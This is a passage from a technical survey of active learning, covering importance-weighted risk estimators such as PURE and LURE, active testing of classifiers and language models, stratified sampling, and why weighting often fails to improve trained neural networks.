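Other theoretical work has focused on guarantees for individual problems instead of the worst case. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) gives an algorithm that makes at most on the order of log |H| times as many queries as the best possible algorithm for the same problem. If the class H contains a million classifiers, log |H| is about 14, so the guarantee is useful mainly where the best algorithm reduces the number of labels by much more than a factor of 14. Zhu proved near-optimal guarantees for neural networks,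 but the algorithms require the noise level and the smoothness of the functions being learned, which people rarely know in practice.

### Early experiments

The experiments with the three weighting rules date from 2008 to 2015, and those from 2008 and 2010 used linear classifiers and decision trees. To test loss-weighting, Beygelzimer and colleagues took 2,000 images of handwritten 3s and 5s from MNIST, a standard collection of digits, reduced each image to 25 numbers, and trained linear classifiers with the logistic loss. The active learner requested less than a third of the labels and did about as well on test images as a passive learner that saw all of them. The slack used in the proof would have been far too large, so they tried √(d/t) and the more optimistic 1/√t, and both worked.

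They also tested a simpler rule that works with any training program. It trains ten decision trees on random resamples of the first tenth of the data, then sets

p = 0.1 + 0.9 · (largest difference in loss between any two trees).

With the 0-1 loss, this is 1 if any two trees disagree about a point and 0.1 if they all agree. This was the decision-tree learner that used 65.6% of the labels on the same digits. It needed so many because the trees disagreed on more than half of the points. The results on the other five data sets were:

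| Data set | Training examples | Labels queried | Error, passive | Error, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| letter | 14,000 | 75% | 13.0% | 13.8% |
| adult | 4,000 | 40% | 14.5% | 14.1% |
| spambase | 3,221 | 44% | 8.9% | 9.0% |
| yeast | 1,000 | 82% | 28.6% | 28.8% |
| pima | 538 | 68% | 26.4% | 23.3% |

The largest improvement, on pima, is about seven test examples out of 230 and could easily be due to chance. The largest loss, on letter, is about 48 out of 6,000, which is harder to attribute to chance but still not much more than chance could produce. Overall, the active learner lost little or no accuracy.

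It is less clear whether choosing the queries carefully saved the labels, because the passive learner in the table used every label. A passive learner given a random 75% of the labels on letter might also have come close to 13.0%.

Beygelzimer and colleagues did make that comparison in 2010, by plotting test error against the number of labels for both learners. They used decision trees again, and produced the opponent h′ by changing the label at the branch that classifies the new point. On 4,000 images of 3s and 5s, the active learner was barely better than a passive one with the same number of labels. On all ten digits, with 60,000 training images, the improvement was moderate. On KDDCUP99, a set of network connection records used for intrusion detection, it was substantial, even with few labels.

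The same two digits gave a saving of more than two thirds in one experiment and almost nothing in another. The experiments used different classifiers, query rules and baselines, and the 2010 baseline is the one that matters to somebody with a fixed labelling budget. The pattern across the three tasks fits the theory reasonably well. KDDCUP99 is much less noisy than the 3s and 5s, so ν is lower and there are more labels to save. On the digits, the active learner seemed to need an initial phase in which it did no better than random sampling, which is expected while the disagreement region is still large.

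The 2015 Active Cover paper included a broader comparison, using streams simulated from many data sets. Agnostic active learning usually beat passive learning, but the size of the improvement depended on how carefully the experimenters chose the algorithms' settings. One such setting is C₀ in the 2010 rule. If C₀ is too high, the learner queries nearly everything, and if it is too low, large weights make the learner's choices erratic.

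In a simulation, the experimenter already has all the labels and can rerun the stream with many settings, but someone paying for labels gets one run, and trying another setting may mean buying different labels. Beygelzimer and colleagues pointed out in 2008 that recording the query probabilities partly solves this problem, because the weighted labels from one run can be used to estimate how another version of the algorithm would have performed. These estimates are subject to the same variance as anything else computed from the weights, and are least reliable for settings that would have queried points the first run mostly skipped.

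## Correcting labels drawn from a fixed pool, and measuring a model with them

The weights so far apply to a stream, where the learner flips a separate coin for each point. In a pool, the learner draws one point to label, removes it, and draws the next from those left. Weighting each label by the inverse of the probability of drawing its point no longer removes the bias, because the learner can't draw the same point twice.

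Suppose a pool has three points, and a fixed classifier has a loss of 0 on two easy points and 1 on a hard one, so its average loss is 1/3. The learner draws the hard point with probability 0.5 and each easy point with probability 0.25. If it labels one point and reports that point's loss, the expected result is 0.5, which is too high.

Let N be the number of points in the pool and q the probability of drawing a given point. A weight of 1/(N · q) corrects a single draw. A uniform draw has q = 1/N and gets a weight of 1. The hard point's weight is 1/(3 × 0.5) = 2/3, so the expected result is 0.5 × 2/3 = 1/3.

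The learner now draws again from the two remaining points, with their relative chances unchanged. If the hard point was drawn first, only easy points are left and the next loss must be 0. If an easy point was drawn first, which happens half the time, the hard point now has a probability of 2/3 and a weight of 1/2. The weighted loss from this second draw averages 0.5 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, half of what it should be. The average over both draws is 1/4, so the estimate is now too low.

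Each draw estimates only the loss on the points still in the pool, and a learner that is good at finding hard points soon removes most of that loss from the pool. Farquhar and colleagues point out that these weights don't even give a consistent estimate.

If the learner put each point back after drawing it, every draw would come from the full pool, which would solve the problem. But the learner could then draw the same point again, and labeling a point twice usually adds no information.

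### Adding back the losses already seen

The missing losses all belong to points the learner has already labelled, so it knows them exactly and can add them back. Let ℓₘ be the loss on the m-th point drawn and qₘ the probability of drawing it at that step. Farquhar and colleagues define

aₘ = ℓₘ/(N · qₘ) + (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₘ₋₁)/N.

The left-hand term estimates the contribution of the points still in the pool, and the right-hand term is the exact contribution of the points drawn earlier. Given the earlier draws, the expected value of aₘ is the average loss over the whole pool, because qₘ cancels just as the query probability did in a stream. The mean of a₁ to a_M, where M is the number of labels, is the plain unbiased risk estimator (PURE).

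PURE weights labels unevenly even when the learner draws uniformly at random. With 50 labels from a pool of 100, it gives the first label a weight of 1.49 and the last a weight of 0.51, whereas an ordinary average would give every label a weight of 1. The weights differ because the first loss also appears in all 49 later terms, while the last loss appears only once. The estimate is still unbiased, but the uneven weights make it noisier than necessary.

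### Levelling the weights

Every aₘ has the right expected value, so any weighted average of them does too, as long as the coefficients don't depend on the data. Farquhar and colleagues chose coefficients that make the expected weight of each label equal to 1, whenever the learner drew it. They are

cₘ = N(N − M)/((N − m)(N − m + 1)),

which increase with m and so give the later terms more influence. The result is the levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE. It is the average of vₘ · ℓₘ over the M labels, with

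vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1/((N − m + 1) · qₘ) − 1).

The formula has three parts:

- At draw m there are N − m + 1 points left, so a uniform draw would have probability 1/(N − m + 1). The fraction 1/((N − m + 1) · qₘ) compares this with the actual probability. It is below 1 for a point the learner favoured and above 1 for a point it was unlikely to draw.
- Subtracting 1 leaves the size of the correction, which is zero for a uniform draw.
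- The factor (N − M)/(N − m) scales the correction down for early draws, whose losses also enter the later terms exactly. As M approaches N, the weights of all but the last few labels approach 1. Once the learner has labelled the whole pool, every weight is 1.

With a single draw, vₘ reduces to the weight 1/(N · q). With two draws from the three-point pool, the possible results are:

| When the learner draws the hard point | Probability | Plain average | 1/(N · q) weights | PURE | LURE |
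|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/12 |
| Second | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Never | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected result | | 5/12 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

PURE and LURE are both unbiased, but LURE's standard deviation is 0.15 and PURE's is 0.19. Two uniform draws would give 0.24, so choosing the points carefully and correcting for the choice is more precise here than sampling at random.

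Farquhar and colleagues prove that LURE never has a higher variance than PURE, provided that the noise per draw doesn't grow too much as labelling continues. They also prove that both are consistent if the pool grows in proportion to the number of labels and every remaining point always has a probability of at least β/N of being drawn, for some fixed β above zero. The second requirement is the positivity condition adapted to a growing pool.

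### Always picking the top-scoring point

Many active learners, including plain uncertainty sampling, always label the highest-scoring point, which violates positivity. The LURE formula still produces an estimate, but a misleading one. Suppose a learner picks ten points from a pool of 1,000 this way and the classifier is wrong on all ten. Its error rate on the pool must be at least 1%, yet LURE gives about 0.6%.

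As in a stream, the estimate leaves out the loss on points the learner can never draw. Farquhar and colleagues note that this may be acceptable when that loss is small, but they generally prefer to make selection random in one of two ways.

The simpler method is to pick a point uniformly at random with some small probability, and otherwise pick the top one. This makes the estimate unbiased but can waste most of the labels. If 10% of picks are random, any point other than the top one gets a weight of about 10 when the learner draws it, while in a large pool the top picks get weights close to zero. An estimate from 500 labels would then depend almost entirely on the 50 or so random ones.

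A softmax spreads the probability more evenly. It draws each point with a probability proportional to e raised to its score, so scores of 0, 0 and 0.69 give the probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 from the example. Multiplying all the scores by a constant makes the learner more or less selective. High-scoring points still come up most often, but moderately high ones have a reasonable chance, and few labels need extreme weights.

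### The ideal sampling probabilities

If the learner draws each point with a probability proportional to its loss, PURE and LURE both exactly equal the pool's average loss after any number of draws. Suppose the three losses are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, which average 1/3, and the learner uses them as the probabilities. Whichever point it draws, the loss divided by 3q is 1/3.

Nobody can do this in practice, because computing the losses requires the labels. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) checked the result in *Active Testing* by giving the sampler the true losses, and a single label was enough. A real sampler has to predict the losses. If the labels are noisy, even perfect knowledge of how they depend on the inputs wouldn't make the estimate exact, because it would give only the average loss at each point.

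Kossen and colleagues (2021) therefore sampled points in proportion to their expected loss. Later work uses the square root of the expected squared loss, which minimises the variance of a single weighted draw. Under the 0-1 loss, if the classifier has a 25% chance of being wrong on one point and a 1% chance on another, the 2021 rule makes the riskier point 25 times as likely to be drawn. The later rule makes it only five times as likely, so a mistake on the safer point gets a smaller weight.

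### Active testing

Testing a classifier takes labels too, and somebody who can afford only 500 labels for training can rarely afford 10,000 for testing. Active testing chooses which test points to label and uses LURE to estimate the risk. The weights suit this job well because the model under test, called the target model, is fixed before the test labels arrive. (Training on weighted labels is less straightforward, since the model then depends on the same labels.)

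The method of Kossen and colleagues works as follows:

1. Train a surrogate, a second model that predicts the label of every point in the test pool.
2. Use its predictions to estimate the target model's loss on each unlabelled point.
3. Draw a point with a probability proportional to that estimate, get its label, and record the probability and the actual loss.
4. Retrain the surrogate if that is affordable, and return to step 2. When the budget runs out, compute LURE.

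To estimate accuracy, for example, the sampler draws each point in proportion to the surrogate's probability that the target model's answer is wrong. Every point also has a minimum probability of being drawn, in case the surrogate's estimates are badly wrong.

The target model could act as its own surrogate, but the two sets of predictions would always match, so the model's most confident mistakes would get the lowest sampling probabilities and the largest weights. In one experiment, Kossen and colleagues trained a neural network on only 250 images of clothing. Sampling by the network's own uncertainty did worse than sampling at random. The best surrogate in that test was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that takes little compute to train and made different mistakes from the network.

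For networks trained on 50,000 images, the surrogate was a group of separately trained networks. To reach the same precision as uniform sampling, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels on the simpler image collections and about half as many on CIFAR-100, a harder collection of photographs in 100 classes.

Good test points are often poor training points. A model learns very little from a point whose label is as unpredictable as a coin flip, but testing needs to include such points because the model will get about half of them wrong. Kossen and colleagues found that a popular active learning score, which measures uncertainty that more data could reduce, did worse for testing than a simple measure of total uncertainty.

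### Language models that classify text

Retraining a surrogate after every label takes too much computation when the surrogate is a large language model. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) avoided retraining by putting a few randomly chosen labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt. They then left the surrogate unchanged, so it had to process the test pool only once.

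The main experiment tested Llama 2, a model from 2023, at 7 and 70 billion parameters, with and without examples in the prompt. The tasks were classifying film reviews, financial news and hate speech, and telling subjective sentences from objective ones. The pools had between 2,200 and 10,000 items, and the label budgets went up to 400. Across tasks, models and budgets, active testing lowered the squared estimation error by a median of 32% compared with uniform sampling, which means the typical distance from the true risk fell by about 18%.

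The surrogate could be much smaller than the target. The 7-billion-parameter model worked well for testing the 70-billion one, and so did an even smaller model from another family. Berrada and colleagues also tried sampling by the surrogate's uncertainty without looking at the target's predictions, so they had to run the target only on the items they labelled. This still worked well. On MMLU, a harder multiple-choice test of general knowledge, active testing beat uniform sampling in most cases, though not when the target was the strongest version of Llama 2.

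The method clearly failed in one case, when the larger model served as both surrogate and target on the film reviews. Berrada and colleagues found that 75% of the 45 reviews with the highest target loss had the wrong label. A strong surrogate usually predicts the same label as the target on such a review, so it predicts a small loss and gives the review a low probability of being drawn. If the review is drawn, its wrong label produces a large loss, which then gets a large weight. Removing the 136 reviews with the highest losses fixed the problem. The smaller surrogate had worked well even with the wrong labels, probably because its probabilities were less extreme.

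Someone testing a model gets only one run, so they also need to know how far off the estimate might be. Berrada and colleagues estimated this by repeatedly resampling the weighted losses from a single run. Their 95% intervals for the size of the error contained the true value 88% of the time overall, and about 94% of the time in most runs with at least 100 labels. The method has no theoretical guarantee, because resampling treats the losses as independent even though each draw depended on the earlier ones.

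### Longer answers and Neyman allocation

People mostly use language models to write answers, often with many steps of reasoning, and LURE has done badly in this setting. Liu, Liu and colleagues adapted the method of Berrada and colleagues in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), averaging the surrogate's uncertainty over every word fragment it generated. The adapted method did no better than uniform sampling on four benchmarks.

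One reason is that a model's uncertainty can be about how to phrase an answer rather than about the answer. Liu and colleagues therefore switched to semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies between repeated answers to the same question, but LURE still failed. They concluded that the weights were the problem. The surrogate's uncertainty was often low on questions where the target's was high, so those questions had low sampling probabilities and large weights.

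Their solution returns to an older idea in survey sampling. It sorts the questions into groups, called strata, and samples at random within each one:

1. The surrogate answers every question ten times.
2. Questions on which all ten answers agree form one stratum. The rest go into four equal strata according to their semantic entropy.
3. Each stratum gets a share of the label budget, and the tester draws questions from it uniformly at random.
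4. The estimate is the average loss in each stratum, weighted by the stratum's share of the pool.

The best rule for step 3 is Neyman allocation, which gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of the loss within it. Suppose two strata are equally large and the target is wrong on 1% of one and 50% of the other. The standard deviations are about 0.1 and 0.5, so the harder stratum should get five of every six labels.

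A tester doesn't know these standard deviations in advance, so Liu and colleagues replace them with √(p(1 − p)) + 0.75, where p is the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one. The square root can't exceed 0.5, so the sampling rate in one stratum is never more than 1.25/0.75, or about 1.7, times the rate in another, apart from rounding. This keeps any label from having a very large weight, even if the surrogate is completely wrong about which questions are hard. Adding 0.75 also makes the sample less selective. If p were 0.99 in the easier stratum and 0.5 in the harder one, the harder one would get about 60% of the labels instead of 83%.

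The estimate is unbiased for any choice of strata and any allocation that gives each stratum at least one label. In 3,000 simulated runs for each comparison, it reached the same mean squared error as uniform sampling with fewer labels:

| Benchmark | Questions in the pool | Surrogate and target | Labels, uniform | Labels, Neyman-style | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 3,000 | Qwen-3.5 4B, 9B | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
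| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | Qwen-3.5 2B, 4B | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | GPT-5.4 Nano, GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench | 4,329 | Qwen-3-VL 2B, 4B | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

These savings are modest. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they come to eight labels. They are worth having if each label takes several experts, but the tester also needs ten surrogate answers to every question in the pool.

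A better allocation rule wouldn't help much. In one test on MMLU-Redux, the method's mean squared error was 83.7% of uniform sampling's, and using the true standard deviations would have lowered it only to 82.8%. Larger savings would need strata that separate the target's mistakes more cleanly. All four benchmarks have answers that a program can check, so the results may not carry over to essays or open-ended advice, where grades are noisy.

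### Adding model predictions

Another way to reduce the variance is to use cheap predictions for the whole pool as a baseline, and spend the labels on finding out how wrong that baseline is. Let ℓ̃ᵢ be the target's loss on point i if a cheap model's guess were the true label, and let R̃ be the average of these proxy losses over the pool. The tester can compute both without any human labels. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, apply LURE to the adjusted loss

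ℓᵢ − λ(ℓ̃ᵢ − R̃).

The term in brackets averages to zero over the pool, so subtracting it leaves the average loss unchanged. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any fixed λ, however inaccurate the auxiliary model is. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary LURE.

In the three-point pool, suppose the proxy losses are 0 and 0.3 for the easy points and 0.9 for the hard one, so R̃ is 0.4. With λ = 1, the adjusted losses are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. They still average 1/3, as the original losses of 0, 0 and 1 do, but the variance of a single uniform draw is 87% lower.

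With the best possible λ, the variance is 1 − ρ² times that of LURE under the same sampling probabilities, where ρ is the correlation between the LURE estimate and the correction. A correlation of 0.8 removes 64% of the variance. If the proxy losses vary about as much as the true ones, λ = 1 helps when ρ is above 0.5, and the more cautious λ = 0.5 helps when it is above 0.25. A tester can also estimate λ from the labels collected so far, but this adds a small bias that disappears as labels accumulate. The correction also makes the ideal sampling probabilities proportional to the size of the adjusted loss, so the tester looks for points where the proxy loss is far from the true loss.

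Ashouritaklimi and colleagues tested this estimator on four tables of numerical data and two image collections, with up to 500 labels and 1,000 runs each. It had a lower median squared error than both LURE and random sampling on almost every data set, although on one of the image collections it only matched random sampling when λ = 1. They also proved that its confidence intervals reach the stated coverage as the number of labels grows, a result that includes LURE as a special case. None of the experiments used language models.

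On the image collections, ordinary LURE did worse than random sampling. One of these was CIFAR-100, where LURE had halved the number of labels needed in 2021. The target models were different, and so were the surrogates: a group of full-sized networks in 2021, and in 2026 a small network that tracked the target's losses poorly. LURE's savings depend on the quality of the surrogate, and with a bad enough surrogate, random sampling works better.

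In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) use predictions to test language models. Their method is meant for organisations that run the same benchmark on hundreds of models, where the main cost can be running each model and grading its answers. A single evaluation on HELM, a broad set of tests, can cost $9,337 in fees.

Their method, Factorized Active Querying, learns from the scores of earlier models. It gives every model and every question a short list of numbers, and predicts from the two lists how likely the model is to answer correctly. If p̂ⱼ is the prediction for question j and zⱼ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, each draw contributes

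(average of all the predictions) + (zⱼ − p̂ⱼ)/(N · qⱼ).

The method favours questions whose outcome is hard to predict and those that reveal most about the new model's abilities, and updates its predictions after every answer. It puts questions back after drawing them, which avoids the problem that LURE solves. If the benchmark is large, few draws are wasted on repeats. In 1,200 uniform draws from 10,000 questions, only about 70 would be repeats.

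On two benchmark suites, with data from more than 4,400 models, the method needed up to five times fewer queries than uniform sampling to give equally narrow confidence intervals. This gain requires a record of how earlier models did on the same questions. If the new model is unlike the earlier ones, the predictions will be worse and the intervals wider, but the estimate stays unbiased.

The intervals rely on an approximation that holds for large samples. Intervals guaranteed for any sample size would be much wider. With 1,200 queries, Azuma's inequality gives a margin of plus or minus 1.57 around the estimated accuracy, which is uninformative because accuracy must lie between 0 and 1.

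Some measures of performance depend on pairs of points, which makes the weights more extreme. The AUC, for example, is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. To use a pair, the tester needs both labels, so the pair's weight is the product of two inverse probabilities. If each point has a query probability of 0.1, the pair's weight is 100.

In *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) reduce the noise for such measures in three ways. They use predictions as a baseline, mix 30% uniform sampling into the probabilities, and divide by the total weight of the sampled pairs instead of the number of pairs in the pool. Dividing by the total weight introduces a bias that vanishes in large samples, but it could reduce the variance significantly in their experiments.

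### When a biased estimate is more accurate

A tester can also drop the weights and use the surrogate to predict the missing losses. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) uses the labels only to train the surrogate, then averages the loss it predicts for every point in the pool. This estimate (ASE) is biased whenever the surrogate's errors don't cancel out.

In return, the tester can always label the top-scoring point, since there are no probabilities to record. ASE also makes better use of early labels. LURE weights each label using the probability of choosing that point at the time, when the surrogate may have been poor, and that weight keeps adding noise after the surrogate has improved. With ASE, retraining the surrogate updates its predictions for the whole pool. In the 2022 experiments on image classifiers, ASE was consistently more accurate than LURE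 for the same number of labels.

Berrada and colleagues found the opposite with language models. ASE did well with the larger Llama 2 model on hate speech, but was otherwise significantly worse than LURE. They had fixed the surrogate to save computing time, which makes ASE's estimate the same no matter how many labels the tester collects. The surrogate's wrong predictions go directly into ASE's estimate, whereas in LURE they affect only which points the tester labels and how noisy the estimate is.

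Whether a surrogate's estimate is better than a random sample's also depends on the number of labels. Suppose a model's true error rate is 10% and the surrogate's estimate is off by 3 percentage points. An estimate from M randomly sampled labels has a standard error of 30/√M percentage points, which is 6 for 25 labels, 3 for 100 and 1 for 900. The surrogate's estimate is therefore better only below about 100 labels, unless the extra labels also improve the surrogate.

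The 2026 experiments by Ashouritaklimi and colleagues fit this pattern. ASE sometimes had the lowest error at very small budgets, but prediction-powered testing overtook it as the number of labels grew. The researchers left ASE out of their comparison of confidence intervals because a valid interval for it would require further assumptions about the surrogate and the model under test.

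## Whether correcting the bias improves the trained model

In training, unlike in testing, the model depends on the labels that the learner is weighting, so a less biased estimate of the risk does not necessarily lead to a better model.

Most people who train neural networks on actively chosen labels ignore the bias. Farquhar and colleagues informally surveyed 15 highly cited papers on the subject and found that two mentioned the bias and none corrected it. Active learning seemed to work for these networks anyway, and the researchers wanted to know why.

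### Linear regression and neural networks

Farquhar and colleagues (2021) trained models on the same actively chosen labels using either the plain average loss, PURE or LURE, and then compared the models' losses on test data.

The linear regression experiment used a pool of 101 points, with five in a small cluster near x = −1 and 96 in two large clusters between 0 and 1.5. The true curve is flat below zero and then rises with a wiggle, so no straight line fits it. The query rule favoured points far from those already labelled, so the small cluster was heavily overrepresented among the labelled points. Without weights, the fitted line shifted towards that cluster. With PURE or LURE, it was close to the line that a fully labelled pool would have given, and the test loss was nearly optimal even with few labels.

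The neural network had about 80,000 parameters and was Bayesian, so it kept a probability distribution over its parameters, from which its uncertainty could be measured. It classified MNIST digits, a task that Farquhar and colleagues had made harder by giving 10% of the images random labels and keeping 100 times as many zeros as nines. The learner started with ten labelled images and added one at a time, favouring images whose labels would give the most information about the network's parameters. After every third label, the researchers trained fresh networks with each of the three losses.

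Here, networks trained with PURE or LURE had somewhat higher test loss and slightly lower accuracy than networks trained with the plain average. The difference was small compared with the variation between runs, but clear in the average over 45 runs. Farquhar and colleagues then tried clothing images (FashionMNIST), a balanced set of digits, a smaller network and another way of approximating the Bayesian calculation. In these tests, the weighted networks did about as well as the unweighted ones or slightly worse.

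The result was much the same whether or not the network that chose the queries was trained with weights. Poor estimates cannot explain this result either, because on the digits LURE estimated the risk of a fixed network with less bias and less variance than the plain average did.

### Do the two biases cancel?

Farquhar and colleagues explain the result with two errors of opposite sign. An active learner queries hard points, so the average loss on its labels overstates the population risk. Overfitting makes that average understate the risk, because a network fits its training labels better than it fits new data.

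Suppose a network's population risk is 0.5. Overfitting lowers its loss on randomly chosen training points to 0.3, and choosing hard points instead raises the loss back to 0.5. LURE corrects for the choice of points but not for overfitting, so the training loss returns to 0.3, which is further from the population risk than the uncorrected loss was.

There are three cases to consider:

- If the sampling bias is much larger than the overfitting bias, correcting it should help.
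- If the overfitting bias is much larger, correcting the sampling bias should hardly matter.
- If they are about equal and have opposite signs, correcting one of them can do harm.

Farquhar and colleagues measured overfitting separately by subtracting the LURE estimate on the training labels from the loss on test data. In linear regression, the overfitting bias was small compared with the sampling bias. On the digits, the two biases were similar in size and opposite in sign, and on the clothing images the overfitting bias was much larger. For each model, the relative size of the two biases was consistent with how correcting the sampling bias had affected training.

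That is suggestive but not conclusive, because Farquhar and colleagues measured the two biases on different networks. They measured the digits' sampling bias on one fixed network that they had trained on 1,000 images, and the overfitting bias on networks trained on the small sets of labels that the learner had chosen.

Farquhar and colleagues call the sampling bias an "ad hoc form of regularization", but matching the sizes of two biases doesn't show that it works as one. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest loss, so adding 0.2 to the loss for every setting of the parameters wouldn't change which parameters are best. To improve the trained network, the sampling bias has to penalise some parameters more than others, in particular those that overfit.

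Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, tried to test the explanation that overfitting makes the weights useless. If it does, a neural network that overfits little should benefit from them, as linear regression did. They used a network that averages the predictions of its shallower and deeper layers and can rely more on the deeper ones as labels accumulate. On nine small regression data sets, starting from 20 or 50 labels, this network overfitted less than a standard Bayesian network. LURE removed the bias from its risk estimates, but training with LURE made almost no difference to the test loss.

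This apparent refutation may not hold, because Murray and colleagues contradict themselves about which bias was larger. The test requires the sampling bias to be larger, and they say in one place that it was on at least some of the data sets. Elsewhere they say that the overfitting bias was larger on the three data sets they show in the main text. If so, the cancelling account also predicts that the weights will do nothing.

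Their own explanation is variance. A trained model's expected error includes its squared bias plus its variance, which can't cancel because neither can be negative. Weighting lowers the squared bias but raises the variance. Suppose that 45 of 50 labels have a weight of 0.5 and the other five have a weight of 5.5. The effective sample size, usually calculated as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares, is then about 15. A straight line has only two parameters and can still be fairly stable with 15 labels, but a neural network is much more flexible and can fit the five heavily weighted labels more closely.

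The variance explanation is also hard to reconcile with the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues, in which weighting made the risk estimates noisier for linear regression, where it helped, and less noisy for the digits, where it hurt. Those figures are for fixed models. The fitted parameters might behave differently, but neither study measured this. Murray and colleagues also suggest that linear regression benefited partly because its query rule was almost deterministic, with a softmax setting of 10,000, but the neural network experiment used that setting and the linear experiment used 1.

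The finding that weights didn't help small networks with few labels is better supported than either explanation of it. Farquhar and colleagues recommend LURE for training mainly when they expect little overfitting, and say it should matter more when the classes are very unequal. The classes in their own digit data were very unequal and the weights still did harm, so the type of model seems to matter more than the balance of the classes.

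### Networks that fit every label

Alternatively, the weights may barely affect the network. If a network fits every training label exactly, its squared error is zero at every training point, so its weighted loss is zero whatever the weights are. Many parameter settings give this same zero loss.

Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss or its many-class version, cross-entropy, which never reaches zero. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights lose their influence with this kind of loss as well. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 photographs of each, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labeled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, that number had no clear relationship to the weights.

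The experiment compared 17 weightings, using a majority vote over nine runs for each. On average, 82% of the weightings agreed about a test image. Among runs with the same weighting that differed only in their random starting point, average agreement was 78%. The majority vote removes some noise from the 82% figure, but the weights evidently had little lasting effect.

A short calculation shows why. Take a training point on the correct side of the boundary, with a margin m, and let c be the overall scale of the classifier's parameters. When cm is large, the logistic loss is close to e^(−cm). Multiplying by a weight w gives

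w · e^(−cm) = e^(−c(m − (ln w)/c)).

A weight of w therefore acts like moving the point closer to the boundary by (ln w)/c. Once every point is on the correct side, training can always lower the loss by increasing c, so c keeps growing and the shift shrinks. A weight of 10 is equivalent to a shift of 2.3 when c is 1, but only 0.023 when c is 100. For linear classifiers, the boundary ends up as far as possible from the nearest points of each class, whatever the weights are.

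The effect of the weights fades if the network can separate the training data, even if the classes themselves overlap. When Byrd and Lipton reversed 5% of the cat and dog labels, the network still learned all the labels and the effect still faded. Leaving out some of the images of one class did change the final network, so an active learner's choice of which points to label can have a permanent effect that weights can't undo. They weighted whole classes, though, and didn't test inverse query probabilities. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small repeat of their work, also found that the effect of the weights is strong early in training and then fades.

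#### When weights still matter

Few people train for 1,000 passes. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, to recognise sentences with the same meaning. With the more extreme weights, its predictions took more than 100 passes to settle, so weights do have an effect when people fine-tune BERT for the usual three or four passes.

Penalising large parameters also preserves some of the effect, because it stops c from growing. But the result then depends on the strength of the penalty, which is unrelated to how the learner chose its labels. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, doesn't limit c and didn't preserve the effect.

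Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, worked out how quickly the weights fade for a linear classifier. After t steps of training on separable data, the distance between the classifier's direction and the widest-margin one is at most of the order of

(log n + D(p* ‖ w) + M)/(γ log t).

Here n is the number of points, γ is the widest margin, M is a limit on the size of the weights, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The distribution p* puts its mass on the points nearest the final boundary. The weights appear only in the numerator of the bound, so they change how fast training converges but not the boundary it converges to. The speed matters a good deal in practice because log t grows so slowly that halving the bound's value at step 1,000 means training until step 1,000,000.

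According to this bound, training is fastest when the points near the boundary have the largest weights. Inverse query probabilities usually give these points small weights, because the learner is most likely to query them. If the data are not separable, the weights also affect the final classifier, because it must misclassify some points and the weights affect which ones.

Wang (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attributes the fading effect of importance weights to the loss function rather than the size of the network. Suppose the loss falls like 1/(cm) for large margins, where m is a point's margin and c is the scale of the classifier's outputs. A weight of 10 gives 10/(cm) = 1/(c · m/10), which is the loss of a point with a tenth of the margin, however large c becomes. In tests on shifted data, losses that decline this slowly beat weighted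 cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy. Wang's theory also indicates that raising the unbiased weights to a power can work better than using them unchanged, so the unbiased weights may not be the best choice for training even where their effect lasts.

The weights' fading effect could explain why training with LURE often made no difference, but not why it was sometimes slightly worse. The weights should also have kept some of their effect, because Farquhar and colleagues stopped training early, using 1,000 extra labelled images to decide when, and because a Bayesian network's prior discourages extreme parameters.

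### Uncertainty sampling as gradient descent

Ignoring the bias sometimes gives a better classifier than labelling everything, as it did on six of Lewis and Gale's ten news topics. Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss*, explain how this can happen.

In practice, people minimise smoother substitutes for the 0-1 loss, such as the logistic loss, and these can have different minima from the 0-1 loss. A point on the wrong side of the boundary counts as one mistake under the 0-1 loss however far away it is, but its logistic loss grows with the distance. A few distant points on the wrong side can therefore pull the boundary away from where it would make the fewest mistakes.

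Uncertainty sampling avoids much of this because it queries only points near the boundary. Suppose a threshold predicts "−" on its left and "+" on its right. Moving it slightly to the right changes the predictions for the points it passes from "+" to "−", which reduces the number of mistakes if most of those points are truly "−". When the learner queries points right next to the threshold, each "−" label moves the threshold to the right and each "+" label moves it to the left by about the same amount, because the logistic loss is nearly linear close to the boundary. The more common label there therefore determines which way the threshold moves on average, and that direction lowers the error rate.

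Mussmann and Liang prove this for classifiers with any number of parameters θ. When the learner adds a labelled point z and refits, its parameters change by

θ_new = θ_old − P⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ_old),

where ℓ is the substitute loss, ∇ℓ is its gradient, and P is a matrix that describes how sharply the total loss curves. If z is a random point, the average gradient is that of the population's substitute loss. If the learner picks z from a narrow band around its boundary, then

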